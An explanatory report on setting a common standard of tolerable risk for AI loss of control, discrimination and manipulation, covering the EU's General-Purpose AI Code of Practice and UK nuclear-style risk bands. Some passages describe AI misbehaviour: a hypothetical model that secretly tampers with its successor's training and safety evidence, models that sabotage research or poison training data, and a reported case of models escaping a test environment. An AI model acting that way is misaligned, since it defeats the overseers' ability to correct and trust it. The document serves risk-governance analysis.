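# Setting one standard of tolerable risk for loss of control, discrimination and manipulation by AI

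## What does it mean to call a risk tolerable, and how do the three harms differ?

In safety regulation, a tolerable risk is one that people live with for the sake of some benefit, provided somebody keeps it under control and keeps reducing it where practicable. Regulators of hazardous industries such as nuclear power have used the idea for decades to decide how safe is safe enough. Governments and AI developers now want an equivalent for AI, mainly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Such a standard could cover loss of control over AI systems, discrimination, and manipulation of people's beliefs and choices, but these harms differ so much that a single standard may not fit them all.

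### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A hazard is a source of potential harm. A wet road is a hazard, and the risk it creates depends on how many people drive on it, how fast, and what happens to them when they skid. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen is also a hazard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the risk also depends on how many malicious people can and would use the model, and on how well prepared society is.

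The distinction between tolerating and accepting a risk owes much to British nuclear policy. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. According to this document, people who tolerate a risk keep it under review and reduce it further if they can, rather than regarding it as negligible, while people who accept a risk take it "pretty well as it is".

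A car journey can involve risks that are broadly acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. The driver's yearly chance of being killed by lightning is about one in ten million. Regulators call such a risk broadly acceptable because nobody normally demands that it go lower. When HSE was writing, road accidents killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain, or roughly one in 11,000, which is something like a thousand times the risk from lightning. Traffic is a tolerable risk because people drove anyway while society kept working to reduce the danger with speed limits, driving tests and seat belts. Drunk driving is intolerable because the law forbids it however much the driver would gain by getting home.

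HSE requires risks in the middle region to be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the top region, a regulator may refuse an activity either because the risk is too great or because the outcome itself is too bad to allow. The second ground will matter for AI, since some people hold that certain outcomes are unacceptable at any probability. The framework is still in force, and in 2025 HSE announced that it was republishing the document with no intention of changing the principles.

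Residual risk is what remains after safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is what an AI system adds to a chosen baseline, such as the world without that system or the world with a competitor's system already on sale. Suppose the yearly chance of some AI-enabled disaster is 1 per cent and a new model raises it to 1.1 per cent. The model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. If ten developers in turn each add that much, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the chance of disaster has doubled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It adds that developers use different baselines, with some comparing a new model with human performance and others with their own previous model or a rival's.

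Marginal risk still matters, because one company that holds back does not remove the danger from the others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, covers both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic commits to reporting the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an oversight trust must approve the report.

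### What companies promised, and what they measure

In May 2024, sixteen companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary. The companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as home governments. The commitments do not list the harms that count as severe or specify what a threshold should measure, and three different measures are in use.

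A **risk threshold** is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

A **capability threshold** is a limit on what a model can do. Under one of Anthropic's thresholds, stronger safeguards become necessary once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

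A **compute threshold** is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as posing systemic risk. In the Act, this means large-scale risk to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

Compute is easy to count but a poor guide to harm. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it for AI are still highly unreliable. Capability is a better guide to harm than compute and easier to measure than risk, because a developer can test what a model can do before releasing it. This is the main reason developers mostly use capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think this is right for now, but they want the thresholds to be based on a limit on risk. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model,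 which maps the routes from a capability to a harm, and use it to find the capability at which the estimated risk would cross the limit. Safeguards would apply from that level of capability upward.

The first step is still the weak one. In 2024 the same researchers found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists a maximum risk, stated as probability and severity, as part of a sound framework. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers still mostly used capability as a stand-in for risk.

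Self-interest can undermine both kinds of threshold. It gives a company a reason to produce low estimates under a risk threshold, and to deny that its model has reached a capability threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that this second incentive was one of the justifications for Anthropic's overhaul of its policy in February 2026. The overhaul also removed the implied promise to pause whenever the company could not keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic now commits to delay only in some situations, chiefly when it has a clear lead over its competitors, which is in tension with what it signed in Seoul.

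Capability thresholds suit only dangers that grow with a model's abilities, and a model does not become discriminatory by getting better at a task. Ziosi and colleagues therefore consider capability-based criteria poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, which tests of model performance alone do not reveal.

### Loss of control, discrimination and manipulation

Definitions of **loss of control** vary enough to change estimates of how likely it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, reserve the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a lower threshold, at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Signals in the Noise*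 (2026) notes that, on a loose enough reading, a chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions qualifies. A limit such as one in a million per year would be absurdly strict for the chatbot's behaviour but might be too lax for what Bengio and colleagues describe. The narrow sense, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them, is the useful one for a standard of tolerable risk.

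Researchers distinguish an active form of loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from a passive form, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust until they cannot take them back. Anthropic's policy gives an example of the active form. An AI company relies on its own models for much of its internal work, and one of them tampers, unnoticed, with the training of its successor and with the evidence staff use to judge whether the successor is safe. No one has died at that point, and the harm is a higher chance of catastrophe later.

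According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), today's AI systems have used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, but this doesn't show that they could cause a full loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes losing control of an AI system from losing the human ability to shape the world, and points out that writers often assume the first leads to the second without explaining how.

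**Discrimination** is worse treatment or worse outcomes for people because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnicity, or something closely tied to it. Suppose a tool screens job applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, and passes 500 of the men and 470 of the women. Thirty more women would have got interviews at the men's rate, but none of the 530 women rejected can tell whether she is one of the thirty. If 200 employers each use the tool on the same number of applicants, 6,000 women lose interviews this way. This harm is diffuse, meaning that it is large in total but very hard to trace to any one event.

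**Manipulation** is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Persuasion is the wider category and includes honest argument. Suppose a user wants to cancel a companion app, a chatbot that people use for friendship or romance. The app is using honest persuasion if it truthfully warns that cancelling will delete two years of conversations, but it is manipulating the user if it tries to make them feel guilty with messages about how much pain they are causing it. Both approaches might keep the same number of subscribers, so measuring how far people changed their minds cannot distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can match human-written content at changing beliefs in experiments, and that real-world manipulation with AI is documented but not yet widespread.

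| | Single event or accumulation? | Reversible? | Observed or forecast? | Countable in deaths? | Who bears it? | Already illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | Usually pictured as one event, but could build up slowly | No, in the narrow sense | Forecast; some component behaviours observed | In the violent scenarios | Potentially everyone, including future generations | No general ban; a few laws require risk management |
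| **Discrimination** | Accumulation | Partly: an employer can reconsider, but lost years do not return | Observed | Rarely | Members of disadvantaged groups | Yes, in many countries, for areas such as employment |
| **Manipulation** | Mostly accumulation; sometimes one event, such as an election | Partly, if people find out | Observed on a small scale; mass effects forecast | Rarely | The people targeted, and others through politics | Partly: fraud, deceptive selling and, in the EU, some AI techniques |

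The first cell is the most disputed. Older writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as an event that either happens or does not. *Signals in the Noise* describes another account, in which people can lose control gradually through drift and dependence. If that account is right, part of the top row resembles the other two rows more than the usual picture suggests, and some of that harm could not be counted in deaths either.

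### One standard or several

If a regulator starts from the top row and writes its limit in deaths, perhaps as an F-N curve (a graph of how often events that kill a given number of people happen), the hiring tool counts as harmless, however many employers use it. If the regulator starts from discrimination instead, it treats every proven case as a wrong, with no permitted quota. Applied to loss of control, that rule would require zero probability, which no developer of a powerful system can demonstrate. As HSE put it, "There is no such thing as 'nil risk'". A standard for manipulation would have to cover how a message affects a person's judgement, which has no bearing on whether engineers can shut a system down.

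Even when every harm is a death, the common unit distorts the comparison somewhat. HSE counted all deaths equally when it compared radiation with road accidents, and admitted that this introduced a bias, because radiation mostly shortens lives while accidents end them suddenly.

Separate standards avoid these misfits but may treat equally bad harms differently. One rule might require a developer to spend $10 million to prevent a harm, while another allows an equally bad one that $100,000 would have prevented. Koessler and colleagues make this a central argument for risk thresholds. If limits for different risks use the same units, regulators can set them at the same level, and safety effort goes where it does the most good. Developers who set capability thresholds one by one can unintentionally permit quite different amounts of risk.

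Koessler and colleagues' argument is convincing for their examples, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, because both cause deaths and economic damage. It is much less clear that the argument applies to an unfair rejection or a manipulated vote. That depends on whether a common unit exists for those harms, and they do not supply one.

In practice, institutions have mostly kept the harms apart. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on social impacts. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on emerging risks. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) instead grouped the harms together in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their first draft limited intolerable risks to misuse of dangerous capabilities.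 After workshops with outside experts, they widened the category to include discrimination alongside manipulation and loss of human oversight, because they judged that the most likely insidious harms would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains. They did not decide how much of each harm would be intolerable or offer a standard severity scale for comparing them. The same problem arose in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, an attempt to cover all three harms in one document.

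## What happened when one European code tried to cover all three harms?

The EU's AI Act obliges companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from their most capable models. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act leaves unclear what this means in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. The Code is voluntary, so a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code or in some other way. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it for the European Commission. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

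The drafters all worked from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale. Much of the later dispute was about the words "specific to".

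### One list, for three months

In December 2024, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed five systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. Two were cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The others were the three harms compared here:

- **Large-scale, harmful manipulation** meant manipulation "with risks to fundamental rights or democratic values", such as large-scale interference in elections.
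- **Large-scale, illegal discrimination** meant "risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination". A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. One example was a biased model that passes its bias on to many applications built on top of it.
- **Loss of human oversight** meant the "inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI", with possible threats to public safety.

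The December draft treated all five risks the same way. For each, a company had to define tiers, or levels of risk, including at least one that was unacceptable. The drafters proposed a performance indicator, the percentage of identified risks with an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100 per cent. Where possible, the tiers would use "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories".

This was the closest the Code came to a single standard. The scale would have let a regulator compare one company's limit for discrimination with another's, but not with a limit for loss of control.

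Discrimination also fit poorly with some of the drafters' selection criteria. They looked for harm that arrives quickly, is hard to reverse, or can come from a small number of actors or events. A biased hiring tool does its damage slowly, through thousands of separate decisions. Discrimination did better on the practical criteria, which included whether international bodies recognised a risk and whether anyone had shown how to assess it.

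### Discrimination becomes optional

In March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues) cut the compulsory list to four risks by removing discrimination. It moved "risk to non-discrimination" to a list of other risks for "potential consideration", alongside privacy, the environment and child sexual abuse material. A company had to take up one of these risks only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Even then, the company did not have to define any tiers.

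The March draft kept manipulation, which it defined as "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons" that leads them to decisions they would not otherwise have taken and is likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. Under its very strict guidance, companies were to assume that the risk existed unless they could rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that their model would enable manipulative or deceptive techniques. The draft also restored the name "loss of control", which it defined as an inability to control autonomous models that could lead to "large-scale safety or security threats".

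The drafters explained in the draft that they wanted the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious but "better addressed" by other laws, such as the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, data protection law and the EU's rules for online platforms. Feedback had also suggested that tiers might not be appropriate for every risk.

The same revision removed the common scale for every harm. The drafters explained that the scale contradicted the freedom they were giving companies to define tiers in different ways. One company could define a tier by what a model can do and another by the damage it expects, and those two tiers can't be placed on one scale. So the common scale would probably have failed even if discrimination had never been on the list.

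Politics may also have played a part. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), two of whom took part in the drafting, report in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that a participant at a workshop on the drafting spoke of the need to lighten the requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. Caroli had worked on the Act as a parliamentary staffer. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weakening of the Code.

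### The final text

The safety chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues and published in July 2025, is a compromise. It names four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For all other risks, each signatory lists those its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using a set of examples that includes non-discrimination. It then decides which of them are systemic.

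A company therefore has to consider discrimination and tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, how it identified its risks. But it can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk and do nothing further about it. Suppose a company finds that its new model rates CVs with women's names slightly lower than identical CVs with men's names, as did its much weaker model from three years ago. The company could argue that this bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and the final Code treats that specificity as an essential characteristic of any systemic risk.

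Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is much broader than the irreversible catastrophe many people have in mind, since it includes a model that engineers can switch off but cannot reliably direct. They define manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This definition includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, so covering that form of discrimination remained compulsory.

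| | December 2024 draft | March 2025 draft | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| **Manipulation** | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| **Discrimination** | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Optional | An example to consider when identifying further risks |
| **Risk tiers** | For every identified risk | For compulsory risks | For compulsory risks; other criteria possible elsewhere |
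| **An "unacceptable" tier** | For every identified risk | For compulsory risks | No requirement |
| **Common scale** | Where possible | Dropped | None |

Benifei, who had opposed the March draft, accepted the result. He told IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, and that companies had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. In CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, he and fellow MEP Michael McNamara say the drafting process struck a balance despite considerable pressure from lobbying and geopolitics.

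### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 of the Code governs this decision. A company must follow it before putting a model on the market, and again if the grounds for its decision no longer hold.

For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers. For loss of control, the first tier might be a model that can tell when it is being tested, and the second a model that sabotages a simulated research project unnoticed in half of its attempts. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, and the company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

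The final Code requires companies to define their tiers by capabilities, though they may add estimates of risk or measurements of a model's propensities. The March draft would have let a company define its tiers purely by expected harm. The final Code thus favours capability thresholds, even though one of its vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2024 paper recommending that companies derive such thresholds from a limit on risk.

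A company may use "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria" if tiers do not suit a risk and the risk is not one of the four specified. This exception makes sense for discrimination. A company could, for instance, limit the gap between the rates at which its model recommends equally qualified men and women for interview. That gap has little to do with how capable the model is.

The code makes no such exception for manipulation, though it arguably should. A model's power to change minds is a capability, but an honest model may have as much of it as a manipulative one. To capture the difference, a company has to use the optional part of the rule and also measure propensities, such as how often its model tries to make users feel guilty.

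The company must leave a safety margin for error. According to Samwald and colleagues, the margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment missed something, or that people get around the safeguards. Suppose the second tier begins at a 50 per cent success rate in simulated sabotage and the new model scores 30 per cent. If the company's earlier tests understated its models' abilities by 10 percentage points, and it expects better tools to add another 15 after release, it should plan for 55 per cent, which is above the tier's threshold. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size.

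**Overall risk.** Finally, the company must determine that each risk is acceptable and that "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable too. This is sensible because risks can each be acceptable when their combined risk is not. If four independent disasters each have a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 250. A company with an overall limit of 1 in 500 would have to reject a model that met the 1 in 1,000 limit for each disaster.

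This sum works only because all four risks are stated as yearly chances of comparable disasters. The Code has no method for combining a small chance of losing control of a model with a steady stream of manipulated consumers or unfair rejections. It also lets companies rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical" instead of giving a number. The overall test therefore requires companies to compare unlike harms, and each has to invent its own way of doing so.

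If the company cannot show that the risks are acceptable, it must not proceed until it has dealt with them, and it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Measure 4.1 lets each company set its own level of tolerable risk. One company could tolerate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe and another only 1 in a million, and both could follow the procedure correctly. The company has to justify its criteria to the AI Office in a report on each model, including its safety margins and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. A regulator can challenge a weak justification, but the Code contains no number to compare it with. The March draft had a more modest requirement, that a company name a tier it considered unacceptable, but this was dropped. The draft's example of such a tier was a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data.

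The Code comes closest to a fixed reference point when it compares new models with those already on the market. Under certain conditions, a company may treat a model that was on sale before the Code came out as a "safe reference model", unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model counts as similarly safe if it scores no higher on the relevant tests and adds no materially different danger. The company is then exempt from some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access. For such models, the working standard is roughly that they should pose no more risk than people already live with.

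### Was it right to take discrimination off the list?

The Fortune report that quoted Benifei covered a letter to the Commission in which current and former lawmakers protested against the March draft. They warned that voluntary tests could let AI providers who "adopt more extreme political positions" warp European elections. The Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and other organisations and academics followed with a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The most detailed criticism came from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

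The critics made a legal argument that risks arising from a model's reach must also count, since a model can fall under the systemic risk rules because of its reach as well as its capabilities. The drafters' reading fits the wording better, because the definition of a systemic risk makes "specific to the high-impact capabilities" a condition in its own right, and the rule for classifying models is separate from that definition.

 

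But the wording leaves the question open, because the Act's explanatory text lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. CDT adds that the duty to report serious incidents covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Both provisions would be odd if discrimination could never count as a systemic risk.

CDT also disputed the premise that discrimination has nothing to do with capability. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better and could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is a real problem for the premise, but the research concerns one type of bias and does not show that a capability threshold would catch that bias.

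The other main argument was about whether existing laws already do the job. Here the critics have the stronger case. CDT went through the laws that the drafters had named and found gaps in each:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, such as a finished hiring tool, and not to the underlying model. A system built on a powerful model may fall outside the Act's high-risk categories altogether.
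- Makers of high-risk systems must manage only those risks that they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. They usually cannot retrain somebody else's model.
- The risk assessments in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act contains no assessment of fundamental rights at all, and regulators were still working out how data protection law applies to AI models.

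Discrimination in areas such as employment is illegal whether or not the Code mentions it, as the drafters could point out. The December draft relied on this by covering only "illegal" discrimination. An employer is still liable for a biased hiring tool, but the employer did not train the model and, as CDT notes, the March draft required the model's developer to pass on only minimal information about the training data. *Civil society's urgent warning* argues that the way developers train and fine-tune a model is itself a source of these risks.

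Some critics objected to the priorities behind the list. CDT (2024) had already complained that the first draft neglected proven harms to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, also favoured a focus on more immediate concerns in *EU AI Act*, its response to the March draft. But risk depends on severity as well as likelihood, and a company cannot wait for a proven case of irreversible loss of control before assessing the danger. This justifies keeping loss of control on the list, but not removing discrimination from it.

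Both sides failed to separate the duty to look for a harm from the duty to state how much of it is acceptable. In the December draft, listing a harm imposed both duties. The second is awkward for discrimination, because a company would have had to write down an amount of illegal discrimination that fell short of unacceptable. Looking for discrimination raises no such problem, so the drafters could have required every developer to test for it and share the results with its customers, without setting any risk tier.

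### What the companies' own frameworks cover

According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, one defence of the March draft was that it made compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that those frameworks were a poor model. The drafters had cited documents from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and the signatories found that only one set out to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse content. Meta and Google, among others, left out bias and discrimination.

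The Code is weaker evidence than it seems on whether the harms belong under one standard, because it borrowed its structure from frameworks that companies had written for catastrophic risks. That structure was likely to suit loss of control better than discrimination.

The place of manipulation has been less settled. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. The Code has not made the level of risk much clearer either, since Ziosi, one of its vice-chairs, and colleagues found a reliance on capability in 2026, after the Code was published.

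### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

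Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* recounts that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. The office was already under pressure to act. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face's platform from outside their test environment. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

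The Commission grouped the harms together again when it announced the start of enforcement. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside loss of control, manipulation and cybersecurity as dangers that the makers of the most advanced models have to address. The AI Office could therefore still press a company on discrimination, since following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

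The other laws meant to deal with discrimination have been delayed. Xinhua reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. Enforcement will depend heavily on national authorities. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, but according to Gao, only eight had done so by March 2026.

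## How do safety regulators decide how much risk to the public is tolerable?

The EU's Code leaves each company to set its own level of tolerable risk. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, regulators set the level, and many publish it as a number. Britain's reasoning is unusually well documented. In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the framework for nuclear power to all industries.

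### The three bands

HSE uses the same three bands for every industry: intolerable, tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and broadly acceptable. It permits an intolerable risk only in exceptional circumstances, and even in the lowest band the operator has a legal duty to take any reasonably practicable precaution.

| Yearly chance of death for one person | Workers | Members of the public |
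|---|---|---|
| **Intolerable** | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| **Tolerable if ALARP** | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
| **Broadly acceptable** | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million |

These figures are for individual risk, the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular person. The limit for the public is stricter because it covers people who have a risk imposed on them for the good of society, such as the neighbours of a power station. HSE describes all the figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. Industry uses them widely, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that it often uses them wrongly.

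HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 a construction worker's chance of dying at work was about 1 in 21,000, roughly a twentieth of the limit. The lower boundary, a risk of one in a million a year, is tiny for one person, but an activity that exposed all 60 million people in Britain to it would kill about 60 of them each year. HSE defends this boundary by arguing that people already face a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and that many activities at this level save more lives than they take. Electricity, for example, kills roughly one person in a million each year but also powers life-support machines.

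HSE chose three bands because it saw a flaw in each of the simpler rules that regulators use. A fixed limit gives everyone the same protection, but regulators who rely on one often plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that waste but sets no limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost, and would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. In HSE's scheme, the fixed limit governs the top band, costs and benefits matter most in the other two, and good practice applies throughout.

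### How much does an operator have to spend?

The test for the middle band comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case. An employer may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice it requires, in money, time or trouble, is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has taken over nuclear safety from HSE, does not consider whether the operator can afford the precaution.

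To compare the cost of a safety measure with the risk it removes, Britain's Health and Safety Executive valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001 prices. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that a life is worth £1 million.

Suppose a new valve would remove a 1 in 200 chance that an accident kills 30 people during a nuclear plant's lifetime. It would prevent 0.15 deaths on average, a benefit of £150,000. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the nuclear industry has in practice multiplied the benefit by a factor of ten for plants at the limit of tolerability and a factor of one for plants whose risk is broadly acceptable. The operator of a plant at the limit would therefore have to fit the valve if it cost up to £1.5 million, while the operator of a plant with broadly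 acceptable risk would have to spend no more than £150,000.

The review, by an independent taskforce, found that ALARP sometimes pushes risk ever lower for negligible benefit. Its best example is the target for radiation doses to people who live near a nuclear site. ONR starts from a yearly risk of death of one in a million and assumes that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5 per cent per sievert, however small the dose. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year. A passenger on one transatlantic flight receives four times as much, and the average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures. Officially, the target is only the point at which inspectors stop asking for further improvements, but the taskforce found that operators and inspectors treat it as a goal.

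The taskforce wants the government itself to define tolerable risk for nuclear power. Operators would not normally have to reduce broadly acceptable risks further, and a test of simple proportionality would replace the existing test of gross disproportion. The courts have disagreed about the existing test, which one Supreme Court judge called "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording".

The criticism of the dose target is persuasive for routine radiation, because people's exposure is easy to measure and compare. It is weaker for rare accidents, because engineers may have underestimated how often those will happen, and a bias towards safety gives some protection against that mistake.

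The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026 (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the promised clarifications, including on definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late by the end of September. The reforms are expected to be complete by the end of 2027 (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to judge safety, and the final version is expected in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

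Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed going further by abolishing its 50-year-old rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable".

### Accidents that kill many people at once

Limits on individual risk can fail to account for the danger of many people dying at once. Suppose a chemical store has a one in a million chance each year of an explosion that would kill all 1,000 of its neighbours. Each neighbour's risk is on the edge of broadly acceptable. That risk would be the same if the 1,000 people faced separate, unrelated dangers, but the explosion could kill all of them in a day.

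Regulators therefore also look at societal risk, the yearly chance that a single event kills many people. HSE proposes to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this criterion for other sites on a decision about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents there, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements.

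The criterion applies to each site separately. If Britain had 500 sites at the limit, an accident of this size would happen about once every ten years on average.

To cover other numbers of deaths, regulators draw a line on an F-N curve. The usual formula is:

F(N) = C / N<sup>a</sup>

F(N) is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The formula gives a straight line on a graph whose axes are both logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies the value by ten. C sets the height of the line, and a sets how steeply it falls. A site passes if its own curve stays on or below the line at every number of deaths.

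If a is 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer to be tolerable, and if a is 2, they must be 100 times rarer. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that when a is 1, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on the line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls a line risk neutral when a is 1 and risk averse when a is 2.

The table compares three lines. The first two both pass through HSE's point of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000, one with a slope of 1 and a C of 0.01, the other with a slope of 2 and a C of 0.5. The third is the Dutch line for hazardous industrial sites, with a slope of 2 and a C of 0.001.

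| Accident kills at least | Slope 1 through HSE's point | Slope 2 through HSE's point | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 people** | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 200 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| **50 people** | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| **100 people** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| **1,000 people** | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| **10,000 people** | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 100 billion |

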